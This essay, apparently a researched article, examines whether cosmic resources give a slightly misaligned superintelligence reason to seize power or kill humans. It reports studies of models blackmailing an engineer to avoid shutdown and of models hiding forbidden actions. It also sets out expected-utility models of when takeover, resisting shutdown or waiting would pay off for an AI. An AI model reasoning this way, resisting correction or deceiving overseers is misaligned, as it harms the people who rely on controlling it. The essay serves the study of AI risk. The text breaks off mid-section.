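# Does the size of the universe give an AI with slightly different goals a reason to exterminate humanity?

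## What is the argument from the size of the universe?

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including planning and technology, would cause human extinction unless its goals closely matched ours. The argument from the size of the universe is one route to that expectation. It starts from the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The endowment is so large that an AI with even slightly different goals would lose a great deal, by its own standards, if humans decided what to do with it. The trouble of getting rid of humans looks tiny by comparison. In steps:

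1. A superintelligence has goals that differ, at least slightly, from human goals.
2. More resources serve those goals better.
3. The cosmic endowment is enormous.
4. So a small difference in goals, multiplied across the whole endowment, is a large loss to the AI if humans stay in charge.
5. Removing humans costs little beside that loss.
6. So the AI removes them.

Step 4 uses the goal divergence, which is how much worse a future run by humans would be than one run by the AI, by the AI's own standards. "Remove" in steps 5 and 6 could mean taking power away from humans or killing them, and the argument supports taking power much more directly than killing.

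Step 1 usually rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he held that intelligence and final goals (the things an agent pursues for their own sake) can vary independently, so that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis concerns what is possible and leaves open what goals a real AI would have. But the argument from size requires only a slight mismatch between an AI's goals and human goals.

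Goals can also conflict without looking opposed. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives an example in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of the gaps she sees in the standard case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, but the two goals conflict if there is too little energy to finish both projects.

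### Expected utility

Steps 4 to 6 treat the AI as an agent that chooses by expected utility, which is the sum of the values it places on the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a driver can either pay £4 to park or park without paying and face a one-in-ten chance of a £60 fine. Not paying has an expected cost of £6, a tenth of £60, so a driver who cares only about money pays the £4. If the fine were £60,000, paying the £4 would be worthwhile even if the chance of being fined were only one in ten thousand.

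The argument from size has the same shape. The effort of removing humans is like the parking fee. It is a fixed cost, one that stays the same however large the universe is, while the amount at stake grows with the endowment. When the stake is large enough, a very small fraction of it outweighs the fee. (Utility need not be money, and it need not grow in step with resources. Whether it does depends on the AI's goals.)

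Real AI systems may not choose this way. Grace grants that an agent which always maximises a fixed measure of value would quickly acquire an interest in controlling nearly everything, since nearly everything gives it some leverage. But she points out that perfect maximisation is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it. She describes a spectrum with a thermostat at one end and, much further along, a system so intent on keeping a room at 68 degrees that it buys research and builds a mining empire. An AI in the middle might act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who makes forecasts and strategic plans but never considers what they could do with other galaxies. Grace doubts that commercial pressure favours the far end, because customers have reason to avoid systems whose single-mindedness does damage. The argument from size therefore applies to an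 AI in proportion to how consistently it pursues its goals across everything it could affect. The multiplication in step 4 does not apply to a loose bundle of habits that happens to produce useful work.

### Why different goals lead to the same wants

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, gives even an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi a reason to be interested in stars. Some goals are useful for achieving almost any other goal, so agents with very different final goals are likely to share them. Bostrom discusses five such goals and credits the underlying idea to two papers that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published in 2008.

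Survival is useful for most goals, because an agent that still exists next year can still work towards them. Even an AI with no fear of death therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from altering its final goals, because a future version with other goals would not finish its work. Greater intelligence and better technology also help with most projects, as do more resources. Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including faster computers, backup systems and defences.

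An AI might also need few of its own resources to acquire more in space. Bostrom imagines von Neumann probes, automatic spacecraft that land, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies onward. The AI would have to use its own resources only for the first successful probe. Expansion could therefore be worthwhile even for an AI that cared only about its home planet, since it could use distant matter to guard the planet and compute better plans for it.

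Bostrom writes in a note that humans "might constitute potential threats" and "certainly constitute physical resources." An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If it comes to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour changes at once, with no change in its goals. The *Instrumental Convergence* page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes the danger to indifference, not malice. It adds that an AI with open-ended goals, meaning goals that more resources can always serve a little better, does best if it doesn't have to share the universe with a rival.

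Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, but not all of them. If an agent's space technology uses too many resources, expansion may not gain it enough to be worthwhile. An agent that arrives late may find that others already hold the parts of the universe it could reach. Bostrom also concedes that the possible presence of other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands.

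### How large the cosmic endowment is

The expansion of space is accelerating, so even light leaving Earth today will never reach some galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the region still within reach the "affectable universe". It is a sphere around Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars and about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe. About three more galaxies move out of reach each year. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on it.

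Spacecraft are slower than light, so the number of galaxies an AI could actually settle is smaller. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated it for self-copying probes at several launch speeds:

- about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light;
- about 762 million at 80% of the speed of light;
- about 4.1 billion at 99%.

Even their highest figure is well below Ord's 20 billion, partly because they counted only bright galaxies and because their probes coast after launch and lose speed as space expands.

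The more striking result is how little energy the expedition would need. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built by taking Mercury apart over about 31 years. With a self-copying payload of 30 grams, their most energy-intensive design would need the swarm's whole output for about six hours to send probes towards every galaxy in range. If the payload had to weigh 500 tons, the launches would take up to 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale. None of this machinery exists. The estimate concerns what known physics permits, and one would expect a superintelligence to get close to that limit.

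Ord also compares the power available to a civilisation at each scale, from the sunlight that falls on Earth to the light of whole stars and galaxies.

| Scale | Power (watts) | Multiple of the planetary level |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 1 |
| Sun | 4 × 10^26 | 2 billion |
| Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Affectable universe | 4 × 10^46 | 2 × 10^29 |

Humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts, a small fraction of even the planetary level.

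For an AI, computation may be the more natural unit. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports his estimate that the endowment could support at least about 10^85 computational operations. That is enough to run 10^58 emulated human lives (lives lived by detailed simulations of human brains), or roughly 10^48 for every person now alive.

### The multiplication

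These numbers make step 4 easy to state. Let V be the value to the AI of the whole endowment, used as the AI would use it. Let d be the goal divergence, expressed as a fraction of V, and let C be the cost of removing humans. The AI gains by removing them if

d × V > C.

Suppose a future run by humans would be 99.9999% as good, by the AI's standards, as one it ran itself. Then d is one in a million, and by leaving the future to humans the AI would lose the equivalent of 20,000 of the 20 billion galaxies. The other side of the inequality is a struggle on a single planet, and an AI that used up everything on Earth to win it would still come out far ahead. Even if d were one in a trillion, the loss would be worth at least a billion stars. Errors of a few orders of magnitude in the astronomical estimates would not change the result.

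The inequality holds so easily because it assumes that value rises in proportion to matter, so that the billionth galaxy is worth as much to the AI as the first. It also assumes a small d, with no account of where d comes from, and C includes the effort of removing humans but not the chance that the attempt fails. That chance is central to *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), by Carl Shulman, an early writer on AI risk. Shulman argues that whether an AI attacks depends on how much it expects from cooperation compared with what it expects from an attack that succeeds and from one that fails.

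### Much to gain and room to spare

People also argue that the universe is so large that a superintelligence would not need Earth and would leave it alone. This is easy to confuse with the argument above that an AI has much to gain by taking such a large universe.

The claim about gain, which concerns the value of everything beyond Earth, is compatible with the claim about room to spare, which concerns how small a part of the total Earth is. In a larger universe, there is more to gain and Earth is a smaller part of the total, so we can't tell from its size alone whether humans would live or die.

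*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2024 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies to the reassuring version of the argument. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare that light to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can afford it, but he would give the money only if he wanted to. Similarly, an AI has slightly more for its own purposes if it gathers all the Sun's light than if it leaves a gap for Earth, so it will not leave the gap without some reason to.

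The size of the universe is therefore not enough to protect us. But an AI might still have a reason to spare Earth, and the smaller Earth's share of the universe's resources, the weaker that reason could be and still be enough.

### Takeover and extermination

The difference between gain and room to spare matters because it corresponds to the difference between takeover and extermination. A takeover is an AI seizing effectively all power from humans, whether or not it then kills them. Extermination is the death of all humans, either as a means to takeover or as a result of what follows it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in 2025, treats them as separate questions. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then living would die, on average across the possible outcomes, and he puts the chance of literal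 extinction at about 25%. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the figures are best read as one informed person's judgement. Still, they show that someone can take the risk of takeover seriously and think that extermination would probably not follow.

The size of the universe makes takeover more valuable to an AI. Whoever holds power on Earth decides who launches the probes and what the probes do when they arrive, and so controls all the resources they can reach. Once an AI has taken over, it already has that control. Killing the remaining humans would add the material of one planet, perhaps some time saved in construction, and some security.

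Of these, security has the strongest link to the endowment. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares (2023) set out why an AI wholly indifferent to humans would destroy them. Most of his reasons concern energy. The AI could burn the biosphere for fuel, or let Earth freeze when it encloses the Sun. But he adds that humans who had built one superintelligence could build another. The second might claim a share of the cosmos, which for an AI with open-ended goals would be a loss on the scale of step 4. Soares thinks it would probably be easier to take humans apart than to make everything the AI builds safe against whatever they build next. He may be right, but an AI in full control could also take away the chip factories and leave the people alive. The threat from a rival is a reason for extermination only if killing everyone takes fewer resources than that or is more certain to work.

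## Can a small difference in goals be a large difference in outcomes?

The argument from size is that a small difference in goals matters a great deal when the resources at stake are enormous. But "slightly different goals" can mean at least three things. An AI might share people's values but weight them a little differently. It might have nearly all of those values but lack one. Or it might want the same kind of thing people want, but for itself.

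An example shows how much depends on which of these is true. Suppose people value joy and discovery equally, and think neither is worth anything without the other. If a share x of the endowment goes to joy and the rest to discovery, they value each unit of the endowment at √(x(1 − x)), so they would choose an even split.

An AI that put 55% of the weight on joy and 45% on discovery would spend 55% of the endowment on joy. People and the AI would each consider the other's future 99.5% as good as their own. An AI that cared about joy and not at all about discovery would spend everything on joy, which people would consider worthless. It would consider the human future half as good as its own, since half the endowment would still go to joy. An AI that wanted joy and discovery only for itself would leave people with nothing, and would get nothing if people were in charge.

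| The AI's goal | What people lose if the AI decides | What the AI loses if people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Joy and discovery, weighted 55:45 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Joy only | 100% | 50% |
| Joy and discovery for itself | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand column gives the goal divergence, which determines the AI's motive. The middle column shows how bad the AI's rule would be for people. Even the AI with slightly different weights would lose the equivalent of 100 million of the 20 billion galaxies within reach if it left the decision to people, so it has the motive the argument describes. But people would lose very little if it took over, unless they also value governing themselves. Killing them would also destroy joy that the AI values.

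These percentages depend on how the parts of value combine. If people simply added joy and discovery together, a future of pure joy would be as good as any other. A large enough shift in the weights can also be almost as bad as leaving a value out. With a 90:10 split in favour of joy, people would get 60% of the value of their best future, and with a 99:1 split only about 20%.

### Is value fragile?

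In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argued that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality will contain almost nothing of worth. One of his examples is a mind that has almost every human value but never gets bored of doing the same thing over and over. It might work out the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach.

Yudkowsky gave two more examples. A mind might value the feelings that come with discovery, love and friendship without caring whether they were based on anything real, so it could feel that it had helped a friend when it had helped nobody. Or a mind might value everything except conscious experience, and make real discoveries with no one there to enjoy them (though he wasn't sure that such a mind is possible). He thought that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would.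 In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), written earlier the same month, he said that losing any one of sympathy, boredom and consciousness would remove most of the expected value of the future.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not fix the gap in its values, because it would judge any fix by the values it already had, and by those values nothing would be missing. He also denies that boredom comes with intelligence. An efficient agent explores for a while and then exploits the best option it has found. He thinks the human desire for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution.

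Grace replies that this is an odd meaning of "fragile". Yudkowsky's examples show that value is lost when one component is set to zero, but they are little evidence about the effect of small errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But AI systems that learn faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after the method changed. She also says she can't describe a goal that is close enough to human values for an AI to have learned it in training and yet would be a disaster. She asks whether it would be a slightly different idea of justice, or a little more weight on satisfaction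 relative to joy.

The example of joy and discovery supports her point about weights, and there is a more general reason to think that small errors can stay small. Suppose people and an AI each score every possible future from 0 to 100, and their scores never differ by more than one point. If the AI picks the future it scores highest, at 90, people score that future at 89 or more. The AI gives people's favourite future at most 90, so people give it at most 91. They therefore lose at most two points by getting the AI's choice instead of their favourite, however hard the AI optimises and however large the universe is.

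*An even deeper atheism* (2024), by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, discusses the argument that slightly wrong values can lead to outcomes with little value. Carlsmith considers the best formal case for this to be a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. In this version, called extremal Goodhart, two sets of values can agree closely over the situations that people normally meet, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, and the agreement may break down somewhere in it. If it breaks down completely, you can't infer anything about how good a future is by the right values from the fact that it is the best possible one by the slightly wrong values, and it might as well be a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith does not think this proves that an AI's values must be exactly right,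 and he notes that the argument needs a much better account of when and why the agreement fails.

This makes Grace's comparison with faces less reassuring. A system that generates typical faces stays within the range of the photographs it learned from. An AI that optimised the universe would be more like one that searches all possible images for the one that scores highest on its learned idea of a face. That image might still be a good face, but success at generating typical faces is weak evidence that it would be. Cosmic resources widen the search further because they make possible many futures that nobody has ever had to judge.

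A good future can still be likely even if only a narrow range of futures is good, because people can aim for one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because people were trying to build them. How well developers can aim an AI at human values is a separate question from how narrow the range of good futures is.

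### Scarcity and the values left out

Small differences in goals matter more when agents compete for resources. The two agents in Grace's example of red things and cubes are an extreme case, because their goals are fully compatible. Say there are 100 objects, none of them red or cubic, and that painting an object red takes one unit of energy and cutting it into a cube takes another. With 200 units of energy, every object can become a red cube, and neither agent has to lose out. With 100 units, an agent in charge that wanted red things would paint every object and cut none, so the other agent would get no cubes, even though neither agent's goal had changed.

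A bigger universe would not end this conflict, because it would have more objects to paint and cut as well as more energy. The conflict depends on the energy available per object, which does not necessarily increase with the size of the universe.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem based on a similar idea, about values that a designer leaves out. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point, raising one attribute means lowering another. The human sets the goal once, and the robot then pursues it indefinitely.

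If the robot's changes to the world settle down, every attribute that its goal omits ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the resources this freed to raise an attribute in its goal, and do better by its own measure, so its changes would not yet have settled down.

Whether that is a disaster depends on how bad the minimum is. The main theorem gives the conditions under which the human ends up worse off without limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. Diminishing returns help create these conditions, because each further gain in an already plentiful attribute is worth less to the human, while the losses elsewhere continue. When the conditions hold, the result is the same whichever attributes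 the robot's goal includes, as long as at least one is missing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designer values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can't total more than 100. When the designer tells the system to pursue only revenue and engagement quality, the sum of the four rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

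The best feasible mixture is 5 of each attribute, a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, a system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. The total is then about 14.1, so the designer gets 29% less than the best possible outcome. The designer's favourite mixture is also 29% worse by the system's own measure, scoring 10 instead of 14.1. An omission can therefore cause a large loss without making everything worthless, and losses are unlimited only if something can get worse without limit.

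The theorem also assumes that the robot gives the omitted attributes no weight. It therefore applies to an AI that lacks a value entirely, and does not show that slightly wrong weights are disastrous. It also does not apply if the human can step in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the human gains if the robot somehow keeps the omitted attributes fixed. The human can also gain by updating the goal regularly, provided that the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the human can react. Combining the two methods can lead to the best possible outcome. But updating works only while the robot lets the human change its goal, and an AI that had taken over would not need to allow that.

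### How far apart human values are

So far "human values" has meant a single set of values, which is a simplification. Grace argues that they form a region. People would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI that is slightly misaligned with you could have your neighbour's values, or the values you would have reached if you had read a different book. If its values fall inside the region, its rule is no worse in expectation than rule by another human. Incentives can also stop agents with values in a wider region from doing much harm. Most people with terrible values do little harm because doing more wouldn't be in their interest, though Grace expects incentives to work less well on more capable agents.

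Nobody can align an AI perfectly, so the outcome depends on whether developers can get close enough. Grace points out that nobody knows how close that is.

Carlsmith accepts that human values vary and draws a more worrying conclusion. If slightly different values lead to very different outcomes under extreme optimisation, that should also be true of the differences between people. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, the lines all follow the same route, so it doesn't matter which you take. Further on, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, a long way apart. Moral systems similarly agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, because people built them to fit the same familiar cases. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a negative utilitarian,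 who wants as little suffering as possible, may give to the same charities today. If they could rearrange galaxies, the first might fill them with bliss while the second might leave them empty.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* describes a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. Given far more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient producers of pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might regard the other's future as a radical loss. The page's counterargument is that people might agree on good outcomes if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also mentions friends who see nothing wrong with endless repetition of the best experience, or with happiness inside an experience machine. By the standard in *Value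 is Fragile*, acting on their values would destroy almost everything of worth.

Selfishness produces a still wider split in outcomes, even without extreme optimisation. In Carlsmith's example, Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants the same things for Sally. Descriptions of their values could match word for word except for the name, so a change of beneficiary is a deceptively small difference. An AI could learn a selfish person's values with complete accuracy and still want everything for itself, if it learned them as "resources for me".

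Carlsmith extends this reasoning until it implies that everyone should distrust everyone else with the future, and even their own later self, whose values might shift after watching a documentary or having indigestion. He says the assumptions lead toward this conclusion, but he does not endorse it. He thinks many people would produce a far better future than an AI that wanted only paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal.

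If the size of the universe gives an AI with slightly different values a reason to remove humans, it also gives humans a reason to remove one another, since their values differ too. Most people don't feel drawn to do this. That suggests that human goals don't always call for more resources, or that ordinary people don't pursue their goals consistently enough to care about distant galaxies. An AI whose values really resembled ours might share these traits. But no one has ever been able to take all the universe's resources, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could.

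### How closely trained goals match the intended ones

Developers train an AI on examples instead of writing its values down, so how far its goals differ from the intended ones is partly an empirical question. Grace expects the difference to be small and to shrink with more data, with one important exception: a system might understand that it is in training, pretend to have the intended goals, and later act on its actual goals, which could be almost anything.

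Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how training changes the conduct of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI can serve its assigned goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, an AI agent with the goal of serving American interests learns that an engineer called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Models that blackmailed him often reasoned that they could not serve the goal once switched off. The researchers took Claude Sonnet 4, which behaved badly in 22% of such tests on average, and trained it further on different sets of examples.

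Showing the model about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of this material (a token is a word or part of a word) it fell to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of quite different conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. As one step in preparing these conversations, Claude compared each draft answer with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

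In a broader automated audit, the model trained on the advice also behaved better overall than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

This is good evidence that training can instil something broader than a list of forbidden acts, but weaker evidence that the model has the intended values. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests some of its good conduct depended on the role it was playing. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training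 that rewards cheating.

Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) found less transfer in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. They trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on 230,000 about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies differed in the expected order. In conversations further from the documents, the first two copies did not differ consistently. When the models acted as agents, all three scored about the same on average. Korbak and colleagues used only fictional scenarios and skipped the safety training that Anthropic's researchers included, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that the content of the training and what follows it matter a great deal.

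*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is closer to the pessimistic result. Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, so that efforts to shape Claude's character change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from a statement of research plans and doesn't rest on a single experiment, but it draws on a year in which the team investigated real cases of misconduct by models, including attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey adds that newer models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can learn less about a model's aims by reading what it writes.

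Known faults are easier to correct than unknown ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training against ten familiar problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced each problem, worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers produced in up to eight hours. But each of these problems already had a public test. By contrast, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that a model picks up from an older model that wrote its training examples. For some traits, including a tendency to blackmail, they found small sets of prompts for which having a different model write the answers removed the trait but deleting the prompts did not. They can't say exactly which features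 of the data pass the trait on.

None of these percentages measures how far a model's goals are from the right ones. A model that fails 1% of tests might have the right goals and make mistakes, or it might have a serious gap in its values that the tests never reach. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says that developers can't place a model in every possible situation, so they rely on proxies and study how well these carry over to unfamiliar ones. The argument from size concerns an AI with the power to decide what happens to billions of galaxies, which is about as unfamiliar as a situation could be.

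Some alignment researchers nonetheless think current models' values are close to the human range. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considered whether he would rather trust the values Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection or those a median human would reach. He called it "a pretty close call" and said he would probably pick Claude. He remains very worried about future models.

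## Does a bigger universe give an AI a stronger reason to attack?

A takeover could fail, and the simple inequality behind the argument from size leaves out that possibility. An AI that tried and failed might end up worse off than one that never tried. A larger universe can increase the loss from failure as well as the gain from success.

A small model, meant only as an illustration, puts both into one calculation. An AI can either cooperate, which means leaving humans in charge, or attempt a takeover. Let V be the value to the AI of controlling everything it could reach, and let p be its chance of success. The choice also depends on three other quantities:

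- e is the goal divergence, as a fraction of V. Cooperation gives the AI (1 − e)V. (The simpler inequality used the letter d for this.)
- d is the penalty for failing, also as a fraction of V. A failed takeover leaves the AI with (1 − e − d)V.
- k is the fixed cost of the attempt, which the AI pays whether it wins or loses.

Compared with cooperating, an AI that wins gains eV and an AI that loses gives up dV. Either way it spends k. On average, it comes out ahead if

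p × eV − (1 − p) × dV − k > 0.

Dividing by V and collecting the terms in p gives the chance of success that the AI needs:

p > (d + k/V) / (e + d).

V appears only in k/V, which is the effort as a share of the prize.

### Effort shrinks, but risk doesn't

Suppose that e and d are both 0.01, and that a takeover would use up a tenth of what the AI can reach. The formula then gives a threshold of 5.5, or 550%. No chance of success is that high, so the AI would cooperate even if it were sure to win. If the universe were a thousand times larger and a takeover took the same effort, the threshold would fall to 50.5%. At a million times the original size, it would be 50.0005%.

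A bigger universe gives this AI a stronger reason to attack, but only until the effort of attacking is negligible compared with what it could gain. Beyond that point, more galaxies make almost no difference, and the real universe is far beyond it. Even if a takeover somehow used up one of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, this AI would need a 50.00000025% chance of success instead of 50%.

The risk of failure doesn't shrink in the same way, because d and e are proportional losses. If the universe doubles in size, the AI gets twice as much by winning, but it also gets twice as much by cooperating and loses twice as much by failing. Someone who refuses to toss a coin to win £1 or lose £2 has no better reason to accept when the stakes are £1,000 and £2,000.

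If success is certain, d drops out of the calculation and the AI attacks whenever e is greater than k/V. This is the original argument, and it holds in this case because when V is vast, almost any difference in goals is enough. But a small chance of failure can reverse the result. In the earlier example, the AI would lose the equivalent of 20,000 galaxies by leaving the future to humans. If a failed attempt would ruin the whole future by its standards, it would be risking 20 billion galaxies to gain 20,000, so it should attack only if its chance of failing is less than one in a million.

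### What the AI would lose by failing

The answer therefore depends on how much the AI would get by cooperating and how much of that it would lose if it attacked and failed. When k/V is close to zero, the threshold can vary widely, as three cases show.

| Value of cooperation | Value of failure | e | d | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of V | Nothing | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 99% of V | 98% of V | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
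| A millionth of V | Nothing | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | One in a million |

In the first case, the AI and humans want nearly the same future, and a failed takeover would destroy it, perhaps through a war that left nobody able to settle space. In the second, humans survive the attempt, but the future they build is slightly worse by the AI's standards. In the third, the AI is indifferent to humans, who have offered it a millionth of everything, or about 20,000 galaxies. It would give that up for any chance greater than one in a million of getting everything.

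In an extension of the second case, humans respond to a failed takeover by switching the AI off, and then build exactly the future they would have built anyway. An AI that cares about the future but not about its own survival then loses only its effort. With d at zero, the threshold is k/V divided by e, which is close to zero for a large universe. This AI would attack even with a tiny chance of success, although it agrees with humans about 99% of what matters. A small goal divergence makes an AI cautious only if a failed attempt would damage something it values.

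Punishment could supply that damage. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it. If it steals, humans can either accept the theft or pay to take the zinc back and impose a sanction, such as a fine or a cap on the AI's computing power. The AI prefers stealing without punishment to trading, and trading to stealing with punishment. If humans would lose less by imposing the sanction than by accepting the theft, they will impose it, so the AI expects the sanction and trades.

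Thompson's result doesn't depend on how much zinc there is, because humans in the model always recover what the AI steals. If the AI might get away with the theft, a fixed fine becomes trivial beside a large enough prize, as does the effort of the attempt. A penalty still deters the AI in a large universe only if it takes away a share of what the AI could otherwise have had.

### What cooperation is worth

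A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an earlier post by Carlsmith, guesses that AIs would value their best peaceful alternative at close to zero. The commenter expects almost no overlap between an AI's values and ours, and doubts that humans could commit themselves to sharing. In the formula, e is then close to 1 and d close to 0, so even a poor chance of success is enough to give an AI reason to attack. This guess is about values and institutions, and the size of the universe is not evidence for or against it.

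Size does matter if cooperation is worth only a fixed amount. A model that uses time instead of space makes this clear. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns one unit of reward at every step for as long as it runs. While humans are in control, there is a fixed chance s at each step that they shut it down permanently. By taking over, the AI can end this risk at a one-time cost. It also discounts the future by a factor γ, so if γ is 0.99, a reward one step later counts for 99% as much. The most that the AI would pay to take over is

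γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − s)).

The first term is the value of running forever after a takeover. The second is the value of continuing under human control until shutdown. With γ at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the terms are 99 and 50.25, so the AI would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to take over. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up only about 3.7. An AI that valued each step half as much as the one before would not attack even if attacking required no sacrifice of reward and the risk of shutdown were 50% per step. As γ approaches 1, the AI would give up any fixed amount of reward to remove even a tiny risk of shutdown.

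Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it can fail, that failure means immediate shutdown, and that the attempt has no other downside. With a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the AI needs a 51% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile when γ is 0.99, 9% when γ is 0.999, and 1% when γ is 0.9999. The required chance falls because an AI with a higher γ gives more weight to the future.

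A bigger stake leads to more aggression here, even when the AI might fail, because the reward from cooperation doesn't grow with the stake. If humans have a 1% chance of shutting the AI down at each step, it can expect about 100 steps of reward from cooperating, however far ahead it looks. If they would never shut it down, it would have no reason to attack. A bigger future therefore favours attack when cooperation gives the AI a fixed amount, but not when it gives the AI a fixed share of that future.

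### Waiting and killing

In the model so far, the AI decides only once. Saklakov's AI also attacks at once or never, because waiting does not improve its chance of success. A real AI might become more capable with time, and it would lose very little of a universe this large by waiting, since only about three galaxies move out of reach each year. Suppose the AI in the second row of the table could raise its chance of success from 90% to 91% by waiting a year. It would value the extra percentage point as much as four million galaxies, and it would lose only about three by waiting.

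So an AI could have a very good reason to attack but an even better reason to wait. The main argument against waiting is that it might be dangerous for the AI, because humans might, for example, change its goals or build a rival in the meantime.

The AI gains V by taking control, which doesn't require killing anyone. But an AI that gave human lives no weight would choose whichever method of takeover was most likely to work, even if it was lethal. In a large universe, even very small differences in reliability are valuable. If failure would leave the AI with nothing, an extra one-in-a-billion chance of success would be worth 20 galaxies. Killing could also make a takeover less reliable, for instance by alerting people who would otherwise not have resisted. The size of the universe therefore gives the AI a strong reason to choose the most reliable method, but it doesn't make lethal methods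 more reliable.

### Shulman's three payoffs

In 2010, Shulman asked how far Omohundro's ideas about instrumental goals, which Bostrom built on, apply to an AI that could plausibly defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of winning. He argued that such an AI is less dangerous because it is less likely to win and has less motive to choose conflict over cooperation.

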